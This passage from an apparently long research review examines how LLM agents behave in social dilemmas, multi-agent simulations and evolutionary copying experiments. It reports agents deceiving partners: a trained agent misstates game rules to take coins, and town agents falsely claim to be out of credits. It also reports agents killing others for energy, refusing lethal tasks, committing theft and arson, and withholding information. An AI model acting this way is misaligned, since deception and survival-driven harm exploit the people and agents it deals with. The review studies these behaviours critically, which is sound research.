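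These averages come from games against opponents that always cooperated or always defected. Because these opponents never adjusted to the agent's moves, defecting was the selfish choice however long the game lasted. The averages also count refusing to cooperate with a constant defector as a moral failure, so an agent that cooperated with the cooperator and stopped cooperating with the defector would score only slightly above 50%. The low scores of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3-235B show that describing the game in moral terms had little effect on their choices, but a score well below 100% can reflect reciprocity as well as greed.

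### Training each agent on its own reward

The experiments so far in this section tested finished models, adding at most a prompt or some notes. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) trained the models themselves with reinforcement learning in social dilemmas. Two copies played each other, and each learned only from its own reward. The method treats the other player as part of a fixed environment, even though that player is also learning.

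The researchers used three ten-round games. One was the Prisoner's Dilemma, with neutral labels and payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0. In another, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. Each named the amounts it wanted, and if the claims exceeded the supply, each got a share in proportion to its claim.

In Trust-and-Split, the players also exchange messages before claiming shares of ten coins. Each player first privately receives rock, paper or scissors, and each coin is worth 10 points to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins, worth 50 points to one and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. Always giving all the coins to the player who values them more raises the average to 50, and the players benefit equally over time because the winning hand changes.

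Ordinary training made every model family tested, including small Qwen, Llama and Gemma models, play greedily in every game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all the models at first earned more than constant defectors but lost that advantage during training. In Trust-and-Split, trained agents told each other the truth about their hands but then claimed all the coins.

Rewarding both players with their combined score instead produced agents that earned 49.9 of a possible 50 points with each other. Reinforcement learning therefore does not favour defection under every reward. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) supports this with evidence from a different kind of game, in which players have hidden roles. Training made agents better at inferring those roles, and they learned to sway others' votes when explicitly rewarded for doing so.

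Agents trained on a combined score have a weakness, though. Against greedy agents in Trust-and-Split, they earned 17.5 points while their opponents earned 50.6.

### How Advantage Alignment changes the lesson

Piche and colleagues wanted agents that cooperate with cooperators without being easy to exploit. They adapted Advantage Alignment, a method from work on smaller networks. It starts from a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better things went for a player after a choice than they usually do in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces a choice according to the player's own advantage. Advantage Alignment adds a term for the other player:

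credit for a choice at time t = A₁(t) + βγ × A₂(t) × Σₖ₍ₖ<ₜ₎ γᵗ⁻ᵏ A₁(k)

Here A₁ is the learner's advantage and A₂ is the other player's. The sum covers the learner's earlier advantages, and recent ones count more because γ is below 1. The setting β controls the strength of the added term.

Suppose that β is 1, γ is 0.9, and the learner's advantage in the only earlier round was +1. The sum is then 0.9, and the other player's advantage gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A generous choice with an advantage of −0.5 for the learner and +1 for the other player gets a total of −0.5 + 0.81 = +0.31, so training makes it more likely. If the learner's earlier advantage had been −1, the same choice would get −0.5 − 0.81 = −1.31, and training would make it less likely.

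The learner thus comes to help a partner after good results and withhold help after bad ones, which affects what the partner learns. The method assumes that the partner chooses an action more often when it expects more reward from it. If the learner treats generous partners well and retaliates against greedy ones, a partner that cares only about its own reward has reason to become generous. Training requires access to both players' rewards, but the trained agent sees only what an ordinary player sees.

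The researchers also trained agents against older versions of themselves and compared games that began from the same random conditions, which made learning more stable. Even with these additions, every run ended in greedy play when β was 0.

| Game | Average reward with greedy play | Average reward between Advantage Alignment agents | Best possible average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.0 | 2.96 | 3 |
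| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 109.8 | About 128 |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 41.6 | 50 |

Against constant defectors in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the trained agents lost the first round and then defected too. In Split No-Comm, they earned 82.0 points to a greedy opponent's 86.5, while agents that always cooperated earned 68.3 to the opponent's 141.7. In Trust-and-Split, the trained agents earned 26.2 to the greedy agents' 30.0. They also outscored unconditional cooperators in Split No-Comm, 134 to 102.7.

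A harder test is to let an opponent learn to exploit a fixed agent. Piche and colleagues trained a small Qwen model against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort. After about 50 training steps, the Qwen agent began to profit by misstating the rules, for example by claiming that scissors beat rock. GPT-OSS-120B accepted the claim and gave up coins. The same kind of trick worked against GPT-5 nano in the only run with that model. When the opponent trained against an Advantage Alignment agent instead, it did not profit this way and learned to cooperate.

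The method is not yet reliable. Two of the eight training runs in Trust-and-Split ended in greedy play, which lowers the average in the table. If those runs scored 27.5, the other six averaged about 46. All the successful agents were based on Qwen-2.5, and the same settings failed in all three runs with an Olmo model. Every game had two players, so an agent could retaliate against the defector alone, which is harder in a larger group.

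### Ability, reasoning and training

The evidence is clearest for training, because Piche and colleagues started from the same models and changed only the training. Their result shows that rewarding each player separately in a social dilemma can remove cooperation, but not that training on mathematics or programming does the same, so it cannot explain why o1 defected. Comparisons such as GPT-4o with o1 cannot separate the effect of reasoning from that of training, because developers trained the reasoning models differently. Conventional models sometimes reason too, as in the study by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, which asked all agents for written reasons.

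Varying the amount of reasoning within one model avoids most of this problem, but the results are mixed. GPT-4o cooperated much less when it wrote more reasoning steps, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed little. Average contributions from o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, from 9.3 to 12.6 tokens, though the highest setting was run only once and had more free-riding. When Liu and colleagues let Llama-3.3-70B see 80 past rounds, it cooperated 6.9% of the time with written reasoning and 100% without it in the game where reasoning reduced cooperation most. In three other games, it cooperated 100% of the time with reasoning and the same amount of history.

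More reasoning may also make a model follow a rule more exactly without making it kinder or greedier. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) told Gemini how similar its partner was in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A very similar partner will probably make the same choice, so a model's decision to cooperate is evidence that its partner will too. At all four levels of reasoning effort, Gemini defected with dissimilar partners and cooperated with similar ones. As similarity rose, it shifted gradually at low effort, but at high effort it switched sharply near 50%, the threshold the researchers calculated from the payoffs.

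The kind of reasoning a model has learned may matter more than the amount. Liu and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term results in a public goods game. With 80 past rounds visible, its cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in that game and from 34.8% to 100% in a game about trust that was not in the training data. But 98% of the training examples ended in cooperation, so the model may have learned to cooperate regardless of the argument. Its partners were also copies of itself, so the experiment did not test whether it could resist a defector.

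General ability is a weaker explanation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) tested ten agents that needed information from one another to complete tasks. The prompt told them to maximise the group's revenue, and they lost nothing by sending information, so there was no social dilemma. Gemini-2.5-Pro reached 79% of the best possible result, o3-mini 50% and the more capable o3 only 17%. Across eight models, general ability had almost no correlation with the group's results (r = 0.16).

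To find the cause, Yadav and colleagues automated one side of the exchange. When a program answered every request, o3 reached 95% of the optimum, so it could ask for information and finish tasks. When a program made the requests and o3 had to answer them, it reached 15%. They conclude that o3 withheld information. This cannot be a calculated pursuit of its own payoff, because withholding earned it nothing. But o3 may have failed partly because it had too many messages to handle, which would be hard to distinguish from refusing to help. In ordinary play, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests, but its result fell from 50% to 17% when the program requested every missing piece from every agent that held it.

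## What happens in large groups, when users copy whichever agent earns most?

When many people's assistants share an online service with limited capacity, each user gains if their assistant sends more requests. A user who notices that another user's assistant gets more done may switch to it, or tell their own to be pushier. These changes could fill the service with aggressive assistants even if most people began with considerate ones. Willis and colleagues simulated this process with 512 users, and also tested how groups of up to 256 agents behave.

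### From an instruction to a program

One 20-round game with 256 players takes 5,120 decisions, so asking a model for each one would be expensive. The researchers instead asked each model to describe a strategy in words, then turned it into a Python program that plays the whole game. They argue that this resembles real delegation, because assistants will ask users about general preferences but not about every small decision. Having the strategy in advance also lets developers inspect it before anyone uses it.

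The researchers used either a collective or a selfish instruction and expressed each with four near-synonyms. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini each wrote 512 strategies for each instruction and game (public goods, collective risk and common-pool), for a total of 9,216 programs (3 models × 2 instructions × 3 games × 512 strategies). After each round, a program receives the number of others that cooperated but not their identities, so it cannot single out a free-rider.

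Two of GPT-5.4 Mini's programs for the public goods game, each typical of its instruction, show how this works. The collective one cooperates in the first round, and afterwards whenever at least half the group cooperated in the round before. The selfish one defects in the first two rounds and the last. In between, it cooperates only if at least half of the others have done so for two rounds without a decline, and it stops for good after two bad rounds in a row. Working through the code for a group of four over 20 rounds gives these totals:

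| Selfish programs in the group | Each collective program earns | Each selfish program earns |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | – |
| 1 | 38.5 | 41.5 |
| 2 | 37 | 40 |
| 3 | 19.5 | 20.5 |
| 4 | – | 20 |

The selfish program earns more than the collective one in every mixed group. One or two selfish programs do little damage, because they cooperate in 17 of the 20 rounds, but a third selfish program makes cooperation collapse. In a group with two selfish programs, collective users earn 37 and selfish users earn 40. A collective user who compares only these earnings may switch to the selfish program, but that user's earnings would then fall to 20.5. Copying the top earner can therefore leave a user worse off, even if no one else switches.

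### Why larger groups do worse

In the first version of their study, from February 2026, Willis and colleagues mixed the collective and selfish programs of each of six models in every proportion and measured the average payoff. In the public goods game, groups running on Gemini 2.5 Flash or GPT-5 Mini did no better than an all-selfish group unless most of their programs were collective. Selfish programs did more damage in the common-pool game, because a single round in which everyone takes double empties the stock. Claude, Gemini and GPT groups scored close to the minimum in that game unless most programs were collective, and every model did worse as groups grew. In the collective risk game, Claude and Gemini groups did best when about half the programs were collective, since contributions beyond the threshold are wasted.

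Group size matters partly because each player has less effect in a larger group. In the public goods game, a contributor gets back 0.5 of its unit in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64. In the common-pool game, if one player takes double from a full stock, everyone's restrained share in the next round falls by 0.31 in a group of four but by only 0.016 in a group of 64, so overuse in the large group does little harm to the overuser and the others hardly notice it. Because the public goods multiplier stayed at 2, larger groups had a stronger temptation to defect as well as more members, and the results do not separate these two causes.

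Some of the failures came from poor coordination. GPT-5 Mini did very badly in the collective risk game in groups of 16 or more, partly because some of its programs assumed a rota, such as even-numbered players contributing in even-numbered rounds, although the prompt had ruled this out. When the other players did not follow the rota, these programs defected to punish them.

The programs' first moves explain much of the difference between models. In the revised study, the typical selfish program from each of the three models defects at the start of the public goods game and waits for others to cooperate. A group of copies of any one of these programs would therefore defect for all 20 rounds. Gemini's full set of selfish programs includes more that start by cooperating than the other models' sets do, which made its selfish groups the most robust.

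Gemini's collective programs were also the least cooperative of the three models', so its good results may partly mean that the instruction changed its behaviour less. A model that ignores an instruction to be selfish will look safer than one that follows it, so the same caution applies to the February finding that newer models tend to produce worse outcomes when told to put individual gain first. Mistral 7B, one of the older models, wrote nearly the same strategies under both instructions.

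### How the copying works

The simulation of user choice repeats a short cycle:

1. The 512 users start evenly divided among the combinations of model and instruction, and each gets a program from the matching set.
2. Users play in random groups of four or 64 until each has played four games.
3. A user compares payoffs with another user and copies that user's model and instruction with probability 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × gap)), where the gap is how much more the other user earned.
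4. Occasionally, with a probability of 0.25%, a user changes to a random combination.

When β is 1, a user copies an equal earner half the time, someone who earned 1 more 73% of the time, and someone who earned 1 less 27% of the time. Users therefore sometimes copy a lower earner or fail to copy a higher one, but over 2,000 generations an agent with even a small advantage can spread. A higher β makes users follow payoffs more strictly.

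The table gives the final welfare efficiency, on the scale where 0% is the worst possible total and 100% is the best. The last column comes from the February version, which used the six earlier models and a different copying rule. Under that rule, the top 64 users kept their choices while the rest copied others in proportion to payoff, with a 10% chance of a random change.

| Game and group size | Main result (β = 1) | Weaker selection (β = 0.25) | Stronger selection (β = 4) | February version |
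|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods, 4 | 65% | 71% | 49% | 20% |
| Collective risk, 4 | 57% | 67% | 56% | 52% |
| Common pool, 4 | 91% | 83% | 94% | 73% |
| Public goods, 64 | 4% | 19% | 1% | 12% |
| Collective risk, 64 | 23% | 26% | 24% | 20% |
| Common pool, 64 | 15% | 24% | 8% | 5% |

Groups of 64 ended badly under every setting. In the collective risk game, they almost never reached the threshold. Their score of 23% was no better than the score for universal defection in a group of that size, which is (64 − 33) ÷ (160 − 33), or about 24%.

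The results for groups of four vary more between versions of the study. In the public goods game, efficiency was 65% in the revised study but only 20% in the February version, where selfish Claude Haiku 4.5 won all 100 runs. Small groups can therefore help sustain cooperation, but how much they help depends on which models compete and how users copy agents.

A good outcome also does not require collective instructions. With stronger selection, only 12% of users in the four-player common-pool game ended up choosing a collective agent, yet efficiency was 94%. Most of the others had chosen selfish Gemini, whose programs preserve the stock in small groups.

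### Why small groups partly protect cooperation

Willis and colleagues attribute the advantage of small groups to group selection. Some small groups happen to consist entirely of collective agents, these groups earn more, and other users copy them. If half the users are collective, about 8 of the 128 groups of four will be wholly collective, while a group of 64 has a one in 18 quintillion chance of being so. Even if 90% of users were collective, only 0.12% of the groups of 64 would be wholly collective, compared with 66% of the groups of four.

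Lucky grouping alone is not enough, though. In randomly formed groups of four playing the public goods game, users who always contribute still earn 0.5 less per round, on average, than users who never do. Collective programs can do better because most of them respond to what others did. Suppose half the users have a program that contributes until someone fails to, and the other half always defect. Over 20 rounds in groups of four, the conditional cooperators average 22.6 and the defectors 20.8. The cooperators earn 40 each when grouped only with each other, and lose little otherwise because they soon stop contributing. In groups of 64, they almost always meet a defector, so they average 20.0, compared with 21.0 for the defectors.

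The researchers also raised the number of games per generation from 4 to 16, so that each user's payoff depended less on which partners they happened to draw. Efficiency changed by at most two percentage points in any game. Cooperation in small groups therefore does not seem to depend on a few users getting lucky with their partners.

The number of groups matters as well as their size. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested five models in a collective risk game. Six players start with 40 units each and can contribute up to 4 in each of ten rounds. If their combined contributions fall short of 120, everyone may lose what they have left. The models chose each move themselves instead of writing a program. The researchers then used the payoffs to simulate agents copying one another in a population of either six or 30.

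When the population was a single group of six, copying favoured Qwen3-235B, which contributed least relative to the others. With a 90% risk of loss, groups chosen this way reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% when the model was picked at random. In a population of 30, still playing in groups of six, copying favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at moderate and high risk. This model almost always contributed exactly its fair share.

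Members of a single group succeed or fail together, so whoever contributes less always does better. With several groups, agents can see that groups full of low contributors lose their savings. The switch to Gemini happened with as few as seven or eight agents, although the winner could change under weak selection or when Huynh and colleagues removed one of the models. Larger populations can therefore favour cooperation, even though larger groups undermine it. In the simulation with 512 users, moving from groups of four to groups of 64 also cut the number of groups from 128 to eight, which left fewer successful groups to copy.

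### What happens with only two players

With two players, retaliation affects only the defector. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds. With the basic prompt, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies averaged 2.09 points a round against its cooperative ones, which averaged 1.55. The aggressive strategies outscored their opponents but earned less than they would have by cooperating, since two cooperative strategies playing each other averaged 3.00 each.

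The simulation started with 12 players, four of each attitude. Players with higher payoffs were more likely to replace a randomly chosen player, and replacements continued until only one attitude remained. If attitude made no difference, each would win a third of the runs. Aggression won between 4% and 19%, depending on the model and the style of prompt. When each move had a 10% chance of being flipped by accident, aggression won 15% to 37%, probably because occasional exploitation becomes hard to tell from a mistake, so opponents have less reason to retaliate.

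Aggression was harder to displace once it was common. Against an aggressive opponent, ChatGPT-4o's aggressive strategies earned 1.81 and its cooperative ones 1.55, so a lone cooperator in an aggressive population would earn more by switching. When runs with this prompt started with eight aggressive players out of 12, aggression took over in 66% of them, about what chance alone would give.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models. Without accidental moves, aggression won 2% to 27% of the runs that began with equal numbers. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies won at most 12% of these runs, but in the public goods game with groups of 64, its selfish programs ended up with 66% of users when each played 16 games per generation. Newer models therefore do not make selfishness win everywhere.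 Zúñiga Bolívar leaves open whether the difference comes from scale or from the copying rule. The longer game, with 1,000 rounds instead of 20, and the ability to retaliate against one player could also explain it.

However, cooperation can also decline when agents interact in pairs. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied a game in which agents decide how much to donate to a partner, and the most successful agents pass their strategies to the next generation. Cooperation rose over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but fell with GPT-4o.

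### From controlled games to a real service

The programs in the large-group study have two actions, cannot communicate and do not learn beyond their fixed code. The models that wrote them were small and used little reasoning effort, so stronger models might write programs that restart cooperation more reliably or exploit others more skilfully. The game's length of 20 rounds is also known in advance, and nearly all selfish programs defect in the last round. The wording of the prompt also matters, since in the common-pool game, strategies prompted with the word "collective" resembled the selfish ones more than those prompted with "altruistic", "benevolent" or "prosocial".

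The simulated users are equally simple. They see what others earn, care about nothing else and can switch freely. Real users may stay with a familiar brand or dislike an assistant that crowds others out, and they may not know how well other people's assistants perform. The percentages are a poor forecast for any real service for these reasons. Habit and obstacles to switching would slow the spread of aggressive agents, but they would not remove the earnings advantage that makes people want to switch.

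The effect of selection is likely to apply more widely, because it doesn't require selfish intent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026), 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered arithmetic questions, and altered versions of profitable agents' prompts replaced those of bankrupt ones. When agents had to pay for the length of their answers, accuracy fell from 37% to 10% over 25 rounds, even though no agent knew the payment rule or received feedback. The experiment shows that copying successful agents can change a population's behaviour without any agent trying to compete, although it was not a social dilemma.

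In an open world, the result would also depend on whose earnings users compare. In the mixed team that cleaned a river in OpenSocialJax, the agents that cleaned least gained the most. Users who compared earnings only within that team would drop the agent that did the cleaning, but they might copy it if they could also see that a team of five Claude agents earned more.

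## What do agents do when they can also steal, fight, trade and vote?

The programs in the 512-user simulation could only cooperate or defect. In a more open world, an agent may also be able to rob a neighbour, burn down a library, give money away or propose a law, and these actions are harder to classify as cooperation or defection. Punching a thief may protect the whole group but leave the puncher worse off, which would make it a form of cooperation, yet a count of violent acts would treat it the same as an unprovoked attack. Theft moves wealth from one agent to another without reducing the total. Expelling a member can save a group that has too little food, but the expelled member loses everything.

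Researchers who study agents in open-ended worlds count particular acts and record how the group fares. To tell whether a bad outcome came from a social dilemma, they also need to know what agents would have gained by acting differently.

### Killing for energy

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) adapts Sugarscape, a classic simulation in which simple programs gather food on a grid. The paper's grid is 30 by 30 cells. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move one cell, 1 to stay put or send a message, and 150 to produce offspring. It gains 50 from each food source and dies if it runs out of energy.

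Agents see a 5 × 5 square around themselves, although a sample prompt lists objects three cells away, outside that square. They can send messages within a 7 × 7 square and keep notes from the last three steps. An agent can give energy to another agent in view, or kill it and take its energy.

The prompt contains no goal or instruction to stay alive, but it does explain how agents die and that they can "attack and kill" others for energy. The researchers tried milder wordings in preliminary runs and saw similar behaviour.

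When food was plentiful, agents reproduced without being told to. In runs of 1,000 steps with at most 60 agents, GPT-4o shared energy often and attacked occasionally. Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked more when it shared less, and GPT-4.1-mini kept trying to reproduce but rarely shared.

To test extreme scarcity, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere. They ran the trials with the normal prompt and again with one added sentence, which told the agent that it was a player in a simulation game. These are the shares of trials with an attack or a gift of energy:

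| Model | Attacked | Shared | Attacked, "game" prompt | Shared, "game" prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3% | 0% | 16.7% | 16.7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 50% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0% | 83.3% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude-Sonnet-4 | 0% | 16.7% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

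GPT-4o went from sharing often when food was plentiful to killing often when there was none. One attacker told its victim, "Apologies, but I need energy to survive. Initiating attack." But the two settings also differed in the number of agents, the length of the runs and the chance to reproduce, so the change can't be attributed to scarcity alone. Varying only the amount of food would isolate its effect.

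The scarcity trial is also closer to a fight over a fixed amount than to a social dilemma. If both agents stay still, each lives for about 20 steps. If one kills the other at the start, it lives for about 40. The 40 units provide about 40 steps in total either way, so the pair gains nothing from peace unless both would otherwise attack at once and die. Sharing only moves steps from one agent to the other. But the agents could not see that the whole grid was empty, so an agent might have killed to gain more time to search.

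All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so each model probably had six trials with each prompt. In that case, GPT-4o attacked in five trials with the normal prompt and one with the "game" prompt, and a difference that large would arise by chance about 8% of the time. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that the drop reflects a genuine survival instinct, because the model was less aggressive when it had reason to think nothing was at stake. However, Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked equally often with both prompts.

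The paper also concludes that larger models are more aggressive, but its results do not support this. GPT-4.1 and Claude-Sonnet-4 never attacked, while Gemini-2.5-Flash attacked as often as the larger Gemini-2.5-Pro under the normal prompt.

In a separate test, single agents were told to fetch treasure, sometimes from beyond a lethal poison zone. When the route was deadly, three models went from always complying to complying in a third of trials, but GPT-4.1, Claude-Sonnet-4 and Gemini-2.5-Pro always complied. A model that killed for energy did not necessarily put its own survival first, since Gemini-2.5-Pro attacked in half the scarcity trials but still walked into the poison when told to.

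### A town with laws but no enforcement

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents far more to do and far more time. The best-known earlier experiment on this scale was Project Sid, from the startup Altera. It put more than a thousand agents into Minecraft, where they took up different occupations, traded at markets and formed the beginnings of a religion (DeepTech, *AI治理一座城市，15天会发生什么？*, 2026). Akkil and colleagues report that Project Sid ran for four hours, while their towns ran continuously for 15 days.

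Each town has ten agents, more than 40 locations and over 120 tools, which are the actions agents can take. Many tools work only in certain places, so an agent has to go to the town hall to vote and to the library to do research. Agents can also read live news and search the internet.

Agents lose energy constantly and die when it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits and can earn more by presenting its recent achievements to the other agents, who vote on who deserves a grant. Survival therefore depends partly on other agents' votes, unless an agent is given credits or steals them.

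An agent can steal all of another agent's credits, up to ten. Agents can also punch one another or set a building on fire, which closes it to everyone for four hours. The rules forbid all of these acts and the tool descriptions call them illegal, but the software still carries them out. No penalty is automatic, but victims can file a complaint at the police station, and the town can punish an agent if 70% of its members vote to do so.

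The towns lack reliable enforcement, but their agents have a written constitution of five articles, a list of forbidden acts and a profession each. The experiment therefore does not test what happens without roles or rules.

Some instructions conflict with the prohibitions. Agents have a need called Influence, and the prompt lists punching or intimidating others to assert "social dominance" as one way to restore it. The prompt then adds that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator must create conflict, including through "physical confrontations", and the intelligence specialist's role includes the phrase "Take what you can". But all agents are also told to thrive and to do what they think is best for themselves and the community, so their instructions are not purely selfish.

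Every town received the same instructions, so the instructions alone cannot explain differences between towns. They may still have increased crime wherever a model tended to follow them.

### How the five towns ended

Four towns ran on a single model each. The fifth had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues scored the towns on eleven indicators, including survival, crime, voting, exploration, public writing, relationships and inequality. The table gives four of them:

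| Town | Agents alive after 15 days | Crimes | Votes cast in favour of proposals | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | Between 55% and 85% | 0.51 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | Close to 55% | 0.59 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | High, on few proposals | – |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | No votes cast | – |

The paper shows most of the crime totals only as curves on a chart. The figures of 683, 183, 2 and 352 come from the company's announcement, which Felton quotes in *Elon Musk's Grok Ran A Simulated World*. The paper's own total for the mixed town is 237. The paper says this total counts only punches, thefts and arson, but the total includes at least one act of intimidation. The paper also attributes 28 arsons to the agent Flora in one part of the text and 56 in another. The mixed town's total is therefore best treated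 as approximate.

The Grok town lost all ten agents within about four days. The violence began with an exchange of punches on the first day and continued as agents retaliated against one another. Live Science's *AI agents resorted to crime and self-destruction to survive* reports the researchers' view that models committed crimes because they had ample time to develop distinct personalities, but five agents in the Grok town had already broken the law by the end of the first day.

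The Gemini town makes it doubtful that violence killed the Grok agents. Both towns had roughly 46 crimes a day (683 over 15 days in the Gemini town and 183 over about four days in the Grok town), yet every Gemini agent survived. In these towns, agents die only when they run out of energy or when the others vote to remove them. Fighting could have drained the Grok agents' credits or distracted them from recharging, but the crime count doesn't show whether it did.

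It is also unclear whether crime was a social dilemma. Theft resembles one because the thief gains at once, while widespread theft could leave everyone spending time and energy on guarding and revenge. Arson is more obviously harmful to the group, because it closes a shared building. But Akkil and colleagues did not measure whether criminals ended up better off than agents who obeyed the law. If they did not, they were making a mistake or playing a part rather than facing a dilemma.

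The Gini coefficients greatly understate inequality in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues calculated them from surviving agents only, and the highest possible coefficient is 0.9 for ten agents but only 0.67 for three. The Claude town had ten survivors, so its 0.48 is a little over half the maximum. In the mixed town, which had three, the coefficient of 0.59 is almost 90% of the maximum and means that one survivor held about nine-tenths of the credits.

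### Starving peacefully and begging dishonestly

The GPT-5-mini town failed differently from the Grok town. Its agents committed almost no crimes, but all of them died within seven days because they did not do what they needed to do to survive (Euronews, 2026). According to Gizmodo, they made only two proposals and never voted. At least three agents visited the same building in only 23.5% of cases, compared with 88.2% in the Claude town.

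The outcome for the GPT-5-mini agents looks more like incompetence or a coordination failure than a social dilemma, because none of them gained from the others' restraint, and an agent that fails to recharge harms itself first. Voting on grants could in principle be a small public goods problem, since a voter uses a turn and someone else gets the credits. One way to test whether conflicts of interest caused the outcome would be to put a single GPT-5-mini agent in the town with plenty of credits and see if it still starved. If it did, such conflicts would not be needed to explain the outcome.

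The Claude town did best on survival and crime. On the first day, its agents passed twelve measures, including a tax on inactive members. Akkil and colleagues class any approval rate above 85% as rubber-stamping, but the voting rules may explain part of the town's 98% rate. The proposer counts as a vote in favour, and a proposal passes automatically after six more. The town cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, or 5.7 each. If voting usually stopped once a proposal had those six votes, the remaining three agents had no chance to object.

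The peaceful Claude town also had the most confirmed lies. Agents would ask others for a credit, claiming that they had none and were about to shut down, when the town's records showed that they still had some. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 such false claims in the Claude town, seven in the mixed town, four in the Grok town and three in the Gemini town. This is a way of free-riding on others' generosity that a count of punches and thefts does not include.

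The lie totals are a weak basis for comparing the towns, because one lie sent to five agents counts as five and the Claude town had much longer to accumulate lies than the Grok town. The daily rates were similar, at about 1.2 lies in the Claude town and 1 in the Grok town.

To find lies, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash label every logged action, then checked the deceptions it flagged against the records. In the mixed town, it flagged 28. The researchers confirmed 12, rejected or reclassified seven, and could not check the other nine. Some of the supposed lies were true reports of theft and arson. Using the model's labels alone would have more than doubled the mixed town's confirmed total.

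Agents also tried to trade votes and favours, though nothing in the towns enforced these deals. In the Grok town, agents made about 25 offers to buy votes and five to pay for harm to someone else. Across all the towns, the researchers confirmed only two completed vote trades and no completed bribes. In one of those trades, the recipient returned the payment.

### Did the mixed town change its members?

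Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's conduct depends partly on the company it keeps, an effect they call normative drift. They compared how often each model's actions broke the law in the mixed town and in its own:

| Model | In its own town | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

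The largest change is in the Grok agents, which were about a tenth as likely to break the law in the mixed town as in the Grok town. The researchers suggest that better-behaved neighbours restrained them. But Grok agents filled all ten roles in the Grok town and only three in the mixed town. There, Gemini agents were the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, two of the roles involved in the Grok town's first fights. A fair comparison would match each Grok agent in the mixed town with the agent that had the same role in the Grok town.

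Agents running the same model behaved very differently, so roles or chance clearly mattered. Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of the mixed town's 237 offences. The third Gemini agent, the conflict mediator, committed only three, although its instructions called for confrontation most openly.

The change in Claude's behaviour attracted more attention, but the evidence for it comes from one episode. Kade, a Claude agent with the role of risk researcher, committed no offences in 1,826 actions in the Claude town and three in 4,122 in the mixed town. Even at the mixed-town rate, Kade would have had about a one-in-four chance of committing no offences in the Claude town. All three offences were against Flora, who had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each. Kade threatened Flora once and stole from Flora twice.

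Kade's standards may have changed under bad influence, as the term "normative drift" implies. Or Kade may always have been ready to retaliate but never did in the Claude town because nobody there burned down its home. The second explanation is simpler and fits the timing. Researchers could test this by moving Kade back among peaceful agents and seeing whether it continued to steal. Claude also behaved differently among other models in OpenSocialJax, where the payoffs were controlled and the reasons for its behavior were easier to trace.

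The mixed town's crime curve rose quickly and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest this might be a sign of restraint developing within the group, but the company's announcement, as quoted by Felton, links it to the deaths of seven agents. With only three agents left to commit crimes or suffer them, there could be fewer crimes without any change in the agents' attitudes.

### Limits of the comparison between models

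Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times but report numbers from only one run, which they consider representative. They say each town's general character was the same in every run. Without figures from the other runs, readers cannot tell whether a gap in inequality such as 0.48 versus 0.51 is larger than the normal variation between runs, though chance seems unlikely to explain the difference between no crimes and several hundred.

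The models were also not equally matched. Three were small or fast versions chosen to save money, and Grok ran with its reasoning turned off. Newer models have since replaced all four. The paper warns against using the results to rank models.

Emergence AI also has a commercial interest, since *EMERGENCE WORLD* introduces the company's own platform and the company sells "verified, governed" agents to businesses. In the announcement Felton quotes, the team concludes that neural networks alone cannot reliably constrain such agents, and calls for formally verified safeguards. The paper likewise recommends software that blocks forbidden actions whatever the agent decides.

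The experiment did not test that advice, which may well be sound, because it did not include a town with enforcement. Agents almost by definition can't commit arson if the arson tool doesn't work, but they might have found other ways to harm each other. The results also can't show whether the Grok and GPT-5-mini agents would have survived with enforcement. Akkil and colleagues have released their prompts and logs, so others could add such a town and check the counts.

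### Unfamiliar partners in a narrated world

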